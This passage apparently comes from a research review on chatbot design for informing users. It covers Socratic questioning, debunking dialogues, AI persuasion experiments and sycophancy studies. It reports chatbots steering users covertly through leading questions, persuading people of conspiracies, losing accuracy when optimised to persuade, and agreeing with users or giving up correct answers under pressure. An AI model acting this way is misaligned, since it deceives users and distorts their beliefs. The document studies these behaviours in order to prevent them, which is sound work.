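A chatbot could ask the user to write a four-line argument between a café owner and a cashier, then ask which line the owner would object to. This is much shorter than the task Zavala and Kuhn set and may lose most of the benefit, but it would still show the chatbot which side the user can't yet argue.

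### Questions that lead to a hidden conclusion

The most serious failure is steering the user while appearing neutral. "How would a family restaurant survive paying $20 an hour?" suggests that survival is in doubt, whereas "What would a family restaurant do if pay rose to $20?" does not. Even when each question is fair, a chatbot can steer by asking for evidence only when the user leans one way. It can also steer by stopping once the user agrees with it, so on an open issue it should ask everyone the same number of questions.

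In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from a particular set of political values, and the chatbots significantly influenced their attitudes. People with moderate views seemed easier to convince, while some with extreme views resisted. However, the chatbots argued openly instead of using questions to steer people.

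A chatbot can steer people's views without anyone intending it. An analysis republished by The Living Library found that several chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions, but in different directions. Grok tends to move them towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek tend to move them towards the centre-left. A designer who sees users becoming more moderate should therefore check whether a different model would have led them to different views.

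A designer can test for steering by hiding the users' answers and having readers guess what the questioner believes. Suppose the designer collects 100 conversations about the minimum wage, 50 with users who think it reduces employment and 50 with users who don't. An even-handed questioner challenges both groups equally, so readers should guess "it reduces employment" about half the time. If they guess it 75 times, the questions favor that view.

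The designer should also compare how far each group moves. If users who start at 80 percent confidence in job losses fall to 65 and users who start at 20 percent rise to 35, the questions are moving both groups equally. If the first group falls to 60 and the second stays at 20, the questions may be steering users toward doubting job losses. The first group may also have weaker reasons, so somebody should read the conversations before deciding which explanation is right.

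These checks need a benchmark, so the designer can deliberately build biased versions of the chatbot. One copy gets secret instructions to lead users towards job losses, another to lead them away, and a third has the normal instructions. If readers can't tell the two biased copies apart, their failure to find bias in the normal one is little evidence that it is unbiased. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which people in the UK had spoken conversations with an LLM about feminism. One version of the LLM had no assigned stance, one maintained that feminism had gone too far, and one maintained that it had not gone far enough. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI, which shows how much people's opinions change just from putting them into words.

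Another possible benchmark is the deliberative poll, in which citizens discuss policy proposals with one another and report their views before and after. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), people discussed proposals from such polls with an LLM, while a control group chatted with one about travel. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes a comparison of this kind in which the LLMs moved people in the same directions as the polls, on average. Unlike some of the polls, the conversations didn't bring the parties closer together. A chatbot that moves people in the opposite direction from a well-run poll should be examined more closely, but agreement with the poll doesn't prove that the chatbot's questions were fair.

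*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which reading a general warning beforehand gave people some protection against an LLM that was trying to change their minds. A questioning chatbot could also warn users, by saying at the start that it has a view and will give it at the end. Once it has, the user can reread the questions and judge whether they were leading to that view.

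## Answering the user's reasons in conversation

A chatbot can ask for the user's reasons and answer them, giving evidence in each reply. This lets it share much more of what it knows than it could by only asking questions. Some of the largest experiments on AI dialogue have used this format, mostly to see whether it changes opinions.

### How the format works

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested the format on Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Their procedure would work for other beliefs too:

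1. The user describes the belief and what makes it convincing, including any evidence.
2. The model restates the belief in one sentence. The user says whether the sentence is accurate and rates their confidence in it from 0 to 100.
3. The model replies to the user's reasons with facts, other explanations and any flaws in the reasoning.
4. The user answers, and the model replies to whatever objections remain.
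5. After about three replies from the model, the user rates the same sentence again.

A user might think NASA faked the moon landings because the flag seems to wave. The model can reply that the flag had a horizontal rod along its top edge to hold it out. If the user says NASA could still have filmed everything in a studio, the model can ask how thousands of people kept the secret for over 50 years. An essay on the moon landings would also have to cover the shadows, the missing stars and the radiation, which this user may never have wondered about.

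Step 2 is worth keeping because a model that misunderstands the user's belief will spend the conversation refuting a view the user doesn't hold. In the first of the two experiments, about 5.6 percent of people said the model's summary was inaccurate.

Unlike an essay, a conversation like this addresses the user's own reasons and lets the user object. It also usually contains more information and takes longer. A trial that compares a ten-minute chat with a short text changes all four, so it can't show which of them matters.

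### A conversation against a short message

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best result for conversation. In three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, it tested whether LLMs could move people towards an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Some people read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation.

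Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points further on a 100-point scale than reading a message it wrote, or 41 percent more. With GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52 percent. These figures imply the messages moved people about 7 points and the conversations about 10. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Most people can read 200 words in about a minute, whereas the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and had much more room for facts, which seem to matter a lot. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared different instructions for the models, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

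At that rate, a conversation would need ten to twelve more claims than a message to produce the whole gap between them. The average conversation in the experiments contained only 5.6. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 may well have made more claims than the average model, but the number of facts probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The extra time or the chance to object and get an answer may also have helped.

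### A conversation against one tailored reply

In their second experiment, Costello and colleagues tailored the text to each participant's belief to give it a better chance of persuading them. All 903 participants first described a conspiracy belief and their reasons for it. Some then had a conversation with GPT-5.2, others got a single tailored message from it, and a control group chatted about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

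| | Average fall in belief (0–100) | Started above 50 and ended below it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 14.6 | 23.1% |
| Single tailored message | 11.8 | 16.8% |
| Unrelated chat | 1.4 | 1.5% |

With the control group's change subtracted, the single message had an estimated 79 percent of the conversation's effect. The plausible range is 58 to 101 percent, so the back-and-forth might add a lot to the effect or nothing.

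About 5 percent of people who started a conversation left before giving a final rating, compared with under 1 percent of those who got the message. If everyone who left is counted as unmoved, the message has about 82 percent of the conversation's effect.

When a claim is false, these falls in confidence improve calibration but leave plenty of room for further improvement. Average confidence among people who had the conversation fell from 80.5 to 65.9. Someone whose confidence matched those averages would improve their Brier score on the claim from about 0.65 to 0.43, still worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50 percent.

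Every fall in belief counted as progress in the experiments. But some conspiracies were real, and a model that persuaded people that Watergate never happened would score well on this measure. A designer's own test should therefore include a few true claims.

### Which parts of a debunking conversation matter

The first experiment, with 1,290 people and an older GPT-4 model, changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

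| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Model has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Model keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| User expects a debate | 11.9 |
| User knows the model will try to change their mind | 9.1 |
| Model persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts did clearly worse. In that version, the model still told people the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. It averaged 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Because this version removed facts, sources and logical arguments together, we can't tell from it which of them people need.

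The other results are less certain than they look, because each comparison could reliably detect only a difference of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect. Short replies cut the words per conversation from 1,226 to 588 and the claims from about 26 to 18. If each claim adds 0.30 points, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, losing that many would reduce the effect by about 2.5 points, a difference this experiment would usually have missed.

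Still, the table is somewhat encouraging for designers. The model meant to inform people was much less warm than the standard one (1.42 SD lower on a measure of rapport and common ground), but it seems to have worked about as well. This makes sycophancy easier to avoid, because the model doesn't have to win people over by agreeing with them. Telling users in advance that the model disagrees with them also seems acceptable, though it might reduce the effect by up to 6 points.

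Presenting the right fact may matter more than presenting many facts. In the second experiment, people who had often heard arguments against their belief shifted their views about as much as people who hadn't. Perhaps the earlier arguments had never addressed those people's reasons for the belief.

### The same content as an article or a chat

Three other trials gave the text and the chatbot similar content, and none found a clear advantage for conversation.

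Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested prebunking, which means refuting a false claim before people meet it in full, on 5,432 registered American voters just before the 2024 presidential election. GPT-4o wrote articles refuting rumours about non-citizens voting or about dead people on the voter rolls. Some people read the articles and others talked to a chatbot that worked through the same material from a script. Placebo groups got articles or chats about other election topics. Everyone then read real news articles that spread the rumours and rated how far they agreed with them from 0 to 10.

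Across both formats, prebunking lowered agreement by 0.32 points, and by 0.20 points when the researchers asked again after the election. In a simple comparison, the articles lowered agreement by about 0.66 points and the chatbot by about 0.29, a difference just short of statistical significance.

The trial by Linegar and colleagues does not show that articles work better than the chatbot. It assigned only 624 people to articles, against 4,808 to the chatbot, so it could reliably detect a difference between the formats only if that difference was about 0.53 points or more, which is larger than the overall effect of prebunking. The chatbot might be somewhat better than articles or a good deal worse.

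Many people also hardly used the chatbot. Thirty-one percent of those assigned to it sent fewer than three messages, so they may have missed much of the material, whereas article readers could see all of it by scrolling. When the researchers excluded these people and those who had barely opened the articles, the overall effect rose from 0.32 to 0.46 points. But that increase may partly reflect differences between people who engage with a chatbot and people who don't.

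Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had GPT-4 argue against people's views on immigration or on what schools should teach. The two experiments, with 1,862 and 1,819 people, compared four approaches:

- a generic message
- a message tailored to the person's background and beliefs
- a six-turn argument
- a six-turn motivational interview, in which the model encouraged people to find their own reasons to change

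Most of the approaches moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring nor interaction clearly helped. The interview was often the weakest approach and had no significant effect on attitudes toward immigration. Like the conspiracy conversations without facts, it gave people no new information.

This result conflicts less with Hackenburg and colleagues' than it seems to. If conversation had beaten the generic message by 41 to 52 percent in Argyle and colleagues' study too, the gap would have been only about 1 to 2 points. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 points, so they could easily have missed it.

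*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) compared an AI chat, a chat with another person and a written list of arguments as ways to move people towards the middle on whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants. About 280 people in each group received the arguments, either in a chat or as a list. None of the differences between groups was significant, though those who read the list moved furthest on average and those who talked to a person moved least.

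The AI and the human persuaders had the same list of ten arguments as the readers, five for each side, but they didn't use them all. The typical AI chat included four. So the readers may have received more information than the people who chatted, the reverse of what probably happened in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

Walter's experiment also had no untreated control group. It excluded people who started in the middle, so anyone who answered carelessly the second time was more likely to appear to have moved towards the middle. Some of the movement in all three groups may therefore not be due to persuasion.

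People enjoyed the AI chat more than the list and felt that it dealt better with their own concerns. But neither their enjoyment nor this feeling predicted how far their views moved once Walter controlled for how much they felt they had learned and how much they trusted the source. The chat may have had another advantage, though the evidence for it is only self-reported. People who read the list or talked to a person said afterwards that they understood their opponents less well than before, while people who talked to the AI reported no significant change.

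### Why the results differ

| Trial | Text that conversation competed with | Other differences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | A 200-word message | Length, number of facts, time | Conversation 41% and 52% more persuasive |
| Costello and colleagues | One reply to the person's own belief | Amount of text, time | The reply kept about 79% of the effect |
| Linegar and colleagues | An article with the same core facts | Tailoring, how much of the content people saw | No significant difference |
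| Argyle and colleagues | A generic or tailored message with similar arguments | Number of messages, time | No clear difference |
| Walter | A list of the same arguments | The list probably gave more of them | No significant difference |

Conversation's advantage over text is largest when the text gives readers the least information, and it shrinks or disappears as the text includes more of what the conversation would have told them. Much of the benefit of talking to a chatbot seems to come from the information it provides. This explanation is tentative because the trials also differ in topic, model and country, but it fits the finding that conversations without facts do badly.

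The evidence on tailoring is harder to interpret. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, giving the model information about the user, such as their starting opinion, added only 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point. But these were all conversations, so a model without that information could still respond to what the user typed. Argyle and colleagues tailored some messages to people's traits and beliefs, which isn't the same as answering the reason someone gives for a view. Costello and colleagues answered people's own reasons but had no comparison group that read an equally good generic text.

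None of these trials compares a conversation with a long, strong essay of the kind a designer would use. In a better experiment, researchers would ask participants for their view and their reasons, then randomly assign them a strong general essay, an essay written in reply to their reasons, or a conversation. All three should contain about the same number of facts. Comparing the two essays would show what tailoring adds, and comparing the tailored essay with the conversation would show what the back-and-forth adds.

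For now, a sensible default is to ask for the user's main reason, answer it in one substantial message, and invite them to object. Users who are satisfied can leave without missing much, and those who still disagree can get an answer to their objection. This requires one more message from the user than an essay would.

### Whether people learn anything lasting

Fewer trials have tested what people know after a conversation. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues ran randomised trials with 2,858 people in the UK, comparing asking a chatbot about politics with searching the web, a common alternative (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 2025). Both increased belief in true claims and reduced belief in false ones, by similar amounts.

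That is reassuring for anyone who worries that chatbots will leave voters misinformed. It is weaker evidence for conversation, because people searching the web have to find the relevant pages and decide which to trust, and a good essay would also save them that work.

In *Learning Through Dialogue*, Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026) analysed 397 conversations in which 152 people talked with a chatbot about issues such as crime, air quality and unemployment in the United States or India. The chatbot had relevant news articles and acted as a tutor, helping people weigh the evidence without giving them the answers to a quiz they took before and after.

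People's confidence tended to rise more when explanation made up more of the chatbot's text. Signs of reflection in what people wrote accounted for part of this link, and the rest was direct. How actively people engaged, which the researchers measured from words that express things like causes, insight and doubt, accounted for all of the link between explanation and knowledge. An explanation could therefore go with higher confidence, but not higher knowledge, in someone who hadn't thought about it much.

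If this holds up, a chatbot that explains things at length could make passive users overconfident. The evidence is correlational because people weren't randomly assigned to engage, and keen users may both write more thoughtfully and learn more. The study also had no essay group, so we can't tell from it whether essays carry the same risk. But the chatbot wrote about seven times as many words as the users, so they had plenty of opportunity to be passive. Asking a user to apply an explanation before moving on would be a simple precaution.

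Conversations also don't seem to make people better at judging claims by themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), Rani, Danry and colleagues had 67 people spend a month judging whether news items were real or fake. People did better while they could discuss the items with an AI, but by the fourth week they had become worse at judging new items without it. The sample is small, so the size of the decline is uncertain, but there was no sign that people improved at judging items without the AI.

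Linegar and colleagues found that prebunking lowered agreement with election rumours on the topic that people *hadn't* discussed or read about, by 0.48 points immediately and 0.44 points after the election. But all of these rumours were false, so someone who simply became more suspicious of every claim about elections would get the same result. That person would do worse on a test that included true reports of electoral problems.

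### Persuading people of false claims

A chatbot that can find facts to undermine a false belief can also find facts that seem to support it. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports three experiments with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. GPT-4o argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others. A version without safeguards was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it, and the standard version had similar effects. A later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the increase in belief. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, but not every user will have a chatbot with that instruction.

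A model doesn't need orders to mislead people in order to do so. Hackenburg and colleagues used another model with web search to check 466,769 claims from their conversations, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. That share fell when the models tried harder to persuade with information:

| Model | Accurate claims, told to use facts and evidence | Accurate claims, other instructions |
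|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The instruction to use facts was also the most effective at persuading people of the eight the researchers tried. It led GPT-4o to make more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of good ones.

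Training a model to persuade also made it less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one that the reward model predicted would persuade most. With open models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The method also made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so people without much money can use it.

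Not all training had this effect. When the researchers trained models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations, accuracy rose by 4.89 points and persuasion barely changed. The danger seems to come from choosing replies for their effect on opinions without checking whether they are true.

The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. They made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 percent were inaccurate, so a user would hear between six and seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation. Users have little reason to start checking claims when they get an instant, confident answer to every objection, and few would check them all.

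The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, and it was no more persuasive than the same model told to use facts. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no detectable additional effect on persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. If that is right, a designer can insist on accuracy without making the format much less effective. But the fabrication test was fairly weak, because the instruction to make things up raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

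A designer should therefore avoid using opinion change as a training target, and should have a second model check each factual claim before the user sees it. The check will slow the conversation down and miss some errors, as well as replies that are accurate but one-sided. If a user thinks California's $20 wage did no harm, for example, a chatbot could cite the estimate of a 3.5 percent job loss and never mention the estimate of 0.3 percent.

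One way to catch this is to run the chatbot with two simulated users, one sure that the law eliminated many jobs and one sure that it eliminated none. Each should first hear the evidence against their own view, since that is what they are missing. By the end, both should have heard both estimates and the same verdict on which is more likely.

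## Keeping the conversation from agreeing with the user

A chatbot can mislead people by going along with what they say, as well as by trying to persuade them. Even if its replies are all accurate, they may leave the user overconfident, because the user's words influence which facts the chatbot mentions.

### How agreement passes for evidence

Suppose a user is 70 percent sure that California's $20 fast-food minimum wage eliminated many jobs, because restaurants have thin profit margins. The chatbot replies that thin margins make restaurants sensitive to labour costs. The user asks whether owners then have to lay people off, and the chatbot says many would feel pressure to. The user adds that this hurts the workers the law was meant to help, and the chatbot agrees.

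The user may count these replies as three independent pieces of evidence, each 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (a likelihood ratio of 1.5). Confidence of 70 percent means odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.33. Multiplying by 1.5 three times gives odds of about 7.88, or about 89 percent confidence.

But the chatbot only elaborated on the user's premise without mentioning any employment data, and it would have done the same if the law had eliminated no jobs. The true likelihood ratio of each reply is therefore 1, and the user should still be at 70 percent. Even if the first reply had justified a ratio of 1.5, the others only repeated it, so confidence should have stopped at 78 percent. If claims like this are true 70 percent of the time, raising confidence from 70 to 89 percent worsens the expected Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.245.

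Real evidence can have the same effect if the model selects it to fit the user's view. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) proves this for an idealised user who updates correctly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot's examples are a fair sample. Suppose the evidence so far makes theory A 60 percent likely and theory B 40 percent likely. Of 100 users, 60 ask about A and 40 about B, and the chatbot gives each user examples that their theory would predict. With enough examples, about 60 users become almost certain of A and about 40 almost certain of B, whichever is true. Average belief in A stays at 60 percent, so the group as a whole learns nothing.

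Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers must be even. The chatbot was built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and most versions of it received each guess before offering another sequence. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might get 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule.

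| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The chatbot without special instructions did about as badly as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. Praise doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since 11.8 percent of people found the rule with a chatbot instructed to flatter them. Random examples also worked better than contradictory ones, which suggests that designers should have a chatbot choose evidence without regard to the user's view rather than argue with everyone. But nobody has a political or moral stake in a number puzzle, and more people dropped out of the random group than out of the others.

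### People ask chatbots one-sided questions

Selective exposure is the tendency to seek out information that agrees with one's views. *Generative Echo Chamber* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) tested whether chatbots encourage it. In the study, 115 Americans researched universal health care, student debt or federal funding for sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Some used a search engine, and others used a GPT-4 chatbot with or without links to its sources. All the systems drew on the same balanced set of documents.

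The researchers took the share of each person's queries that favoured their existing view and subtracted the share that went against it. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points with the search engine, 15 with the plain chatbot and 16 with the chatbot that gave links. People sent about three and a half queries each, so 15 points is roughly one extra favourable query for every two people.

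This didn't detectably change their opinions or the essays they wrote afterwards. But when they read two new articles, chatbot users agreed more with the one on their own side, by 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for search users. The comparison of queries probably exaggerates the difference between the systems, because search users can also be selective about what they click. They opened 4.5 articles on their own side and 3.3 on the other, on average.

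A second experiment added 148 people who used chatbots with a built-in slant. The lean in people's queries was 43 points when the chatbot shared their view, compared with 16 when it was neutral and 12 when it opposed them. Answers that agree with people seem to lead them to ask more slanted questions. People also didn't rate the agreeing chatbot as significantly more biased towards them than the neutral one, so they can't be relied on to notice the slant and correct for it.

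### What agreement does to confidence

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje, Ye and colleagues report three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which was told to validate their view, told to question it, or given no instructions, and a control group talked about cats and dogs. The second covered abortion, immigration and health care with GPT-5. The third, which also used Claude and Gemini, tested giving facts separately from merely agreeing or disagreeing.

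Agreeing chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeing ones did the opposite. One-sided facts caused most of the effect on attitudes, while people's enjoyment came from validation. If so, making a chatbot less flattering won't help much unless the facts it gives also change.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how an AI's agreement affects people's judgement of their own conduct. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in disputes where Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either took that person's side or didn't. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. Those who got the agreeing version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale,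 and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

The live experiment doesn't show how far an ordinary chatbot would have moved participants, because the comparison version had instructions to treat their actions as unjustified. Some of the gap may come from the comparison version making people feel guiltier. Some participants may also have been right about their conflict. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, neither a more machine-like tone nor a label identifying the reply as AI-generated made any difference.

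The best evidence on ordinary chatbots is more reassuring. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much of $3 to send to a stranger. People said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first chatted for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. One version imitated an ordinary chatbot, and another was instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning.

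With the ordinary version of the chatbot, 62 percent of the considerations raised favoured the user's leaning. It still narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 SD, from about 1.03 SD among those who decided alone. It also reduced people's errors by 0.12 SD on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 percent predicted that the gap would widen. With the more agreeable version, 77 percent of the considerations favoured the user's leaning, and the gap was about the same as without a chatbot.

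A reply that favours the user by 62 to 38 still contains objections, and some of them will be new to the user. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that regular users expect the slant and discount it, which would explain why people who use AI at least weekly converged more. Few of the tasks touched on political identity, where agreement may do more harm, but Conlon and Schwardmann note that chatbots without special instructions had no effect on attitudes even in Rathje and colleagues' political experiments. Ordinary agreement probably doesn't make most people more extreme. The more likely harm is that they miss some of the correction a less agreeable chatbot would have given them.

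### How much current models agree

Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages, covering both leanings on each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies. These included the models behind the leading chatbots as of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance has not grown or shrunk significantly since 2024.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions with two possible answers on which the user had stated a view. Without special instructions, it agreed with the user between 71.7 and 79.9 percent of the time, depending on the subject. A model that ignored users' views would average about 50 percent. Suppose pairs of people with opposite views ask the same questions. A model would agree 75 percent of the time if it gave each person the answer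 they wanted in half the pairs, and gave both people the same answer in the other half.

The model also yielded to users on matters of fact. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, only 59.6 percent of the model's final answers were correct. Instructions to put accuracy first and to change its position only for new evidence or a good reason raised this to 81.9 percent. Its general knowledge scores barely changed, so the instructions helped by making it less likely to abandon correct answers, not by adding to its knowledge.

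### Putting the evidence before the user's view

A conversation that answers the user's reasons has to learn those reasons at some point, but the model doesn't need them while it chooses the main evidence. A designer could use this order:

1. The user types a claim and rates their confidence in it. The program stores both where the answering model can't see them.
2. A separate model rewrites the claim as a neutral question, and the user checks that it still covers what they want to know.
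3. The answering model sees only the question. It gives the main evidence and its own conclusion.
4. The program then reveals the user's claim and asks for their reasons, and the model replies to them.
5. The model gives the best remaining argument against the user's claim, even if it agrees with the claim, and says how strong that argument is.
6. The user rates the original claim again.

The main support for showing evidence before the model learns the user's view is the number puzzle, where people did best with examples chosen without regard to their guesses. This approach would be worth testing on a real dispute by giving the same model the claim before step 3 for half the users. Its main drawback is that the first answer may cover things the user already knows.

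Batista and Griffiths cite research by Leung and Urminsky in which people searched for phrases like "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects", got results to match, and didn't recognise that their wording was biased. A chatbot could correct this bias by rewriting the user's claim as a neutral question. For example, "Why did the $20 wage destroy jobs?" and "How did California raise pay without losing jobs?" should both become "How did California's $20 wage affect fast-food employment?"

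Rewriting a user's claim as a neutral question can leave in an assumption that is easy to miss. For example, "How many jobs did the wage eliminate?" sounds neutral but assumes a loss. To check for this, a designer can write 100 pairs of opposing claims and count how often both claims in a pair produce the same question. The rewriting should be optional, because someone preparing for a debate may want the case for one side.

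The fixed turn for an opposing argument has somewhat better support. Across Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, each 10-point rise in the share of arguments favouring the user was associated with about 0.11 SD less narrowing of the gap. Flattery predicted the narrowing less well than the balance of arguments did. If the relationship is causal, moving from 62 percent of arguments favouring the user to an even split would narrow the gap by about another 0.13 SD. Their randomised comparison of the two chatbots gave a result in the same direction, although the more agreeable chatbot was also more flattering. An even split would be the wrong target on a settled question, so step 5 includes a statement of how strong the opposing argument is.

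In a personal dispute, the missing argument is often the other person's side. Cheng and colleagues found that their agreeing chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. A fixed turn would show the user that perspective, but the model could still present it weakly. The designer should have people who hold the opposing view check a sample of these turns, or use a second model to argue that side.

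Warning users is a weaker remedy. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a perfectly rational user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but doesn't know how sycophantic it is. The warning makes it much rarer for the user to become confident of something false, but doesn't prevent it. Users quickly notice extreme flattery, so a moderately agreeable chatbot may be harder to guard against.

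### What disagreement costs

People often like being agreed with. In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 experiments, average ratings of the agreeing model were higher by 9 percent for quality, 6 to 9 percent for trust and 13 percent for willingness to use it again. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw agreeing chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased.

Naveed and Fain tested how people responded to the accuracy-first instructions by having 200 Americans discuss a four-day working week, social media moderation and a ban on single-use plastics. Although the model had instructions to remain respectful, people rated it lower than the ordinary model by 0.78 points out of 5 for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Their conversations with it weren't significantly shorter, but they were paid to take part, and ordinary users might have left.

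In return, confidence fell in 13.9 percent of discussions with the accuracy-first model, compared with 3.6 percent with the ordinary one. The overall test across the model's four versions fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. These questions had no answer key, so the experiment can't show whether the people who lost confidence had been overconfident.

Users don't seem to want more agreement, and today's models may already be about as agreeable as most people like. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the ordinary model and two versions made to be sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more agreeable chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Tastes could shift with long use, however. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed people for three weeks in one of the five studies in *Sycophantic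 AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, and found that sycophantic AI changed how they approached their closest relationships.

Some of the lost approval may be avoidable. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed the model's tone as well as how often it disagreed, so either could have lowered the ratings. Rathje and colleagues found that validation made the conversations more enjoyable, while one-sided facts made users' views more extreme, so a designer could try keeping the validation and balancing the facts. For example, the chatbot might tell the user that thin margins are a good reason to worry about layoffs, then give both employment estimates and say which it finds more convincing. To test this approach, the designer would need to compare it with a blunter version on users' scores on a later test, their ratings of the conversation, and how many return without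 being paid.

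## Scripting a dialogue for the reader to follow

In a scripted dialogue only the characters speak, so the reader never states a view and the model can't shape its answer to please them. The model has to predict what the reader thinks, as an essay writer does, but it can give that view to a character, who can defend it and turn out to be right or wrong.

### How watching someone else learn could help

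Researchers call this vicarious learning. A typical experiment compares a recording of a tutor teaching a student with a recording of a tutor explaining the same material alone.

The dialogue might work better for several reasons. The student may make a mistake the viewer would also have made, in a beginner's words, and the viewer then hears the tutor correct it. The disagreement may make viewers pay attention and try to work out the answer themselves. *Learning by watching others learn* (2021) notes that questions also show which points matter, whereas a lecture may give few such cues.

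### Recorded tutoring sessions

Muldner, Lam and Chi (2014) had 40 undergraduates watch videos about diffusion, such as the spread of dye through water. The students watched in pairs and filled in a worksheet together. Half saw a tutor teaching a student, and the other half saw one of the same five tutors explaining the material alone. On test questions about unfamiliar situations, the dialogue group improved by 1.08 SD. The monologue group improved by 0.36 SD, which was not statistically significant.

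*Why Students Learn More From Dialogue- Than Monologue-Videos* (Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian, 2017) reports these results and analyses what the pairs said to each other. It gives the gap between the two groups as 0.07 SD, but that must be a misprint, because the test statistic corresponds to about 0.65 SD. The result is also less certain than its p-value of just under .05 implies, because the test assumes the 40 students were independent even though they worked in pairs.

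Students who watched the dialogues made 45 relevant comments each about the content, compared with 28 in the monologue group. They worked out 16.7 of the 22 worksheet answers themselves instead of copying them from the video, compared with the monologue group's 10.9. They also referred to what the student in the video had said about twice as often as to what the tutor had said.

Mistakes seemed to set off some of this discussion. Pairs made 8.4 relevant comments on problems where the student in the video said something wrong, and 5.3 on the others. But harder problems would produce both more mistakes and more discussion, so the mistakes may not have been the cause. Viewers did not learn significantly more from videos with more mistakes or more probing questions from the tutor. Chi and colleagues conclude that viewers learn from the effort a mistake provokes rather than from hearing the correction.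 That is possible, but with only ten pairs in the dialogue group, a correlation had to exceed about 0.63 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a direct benefit.

### Giving one voice the same content

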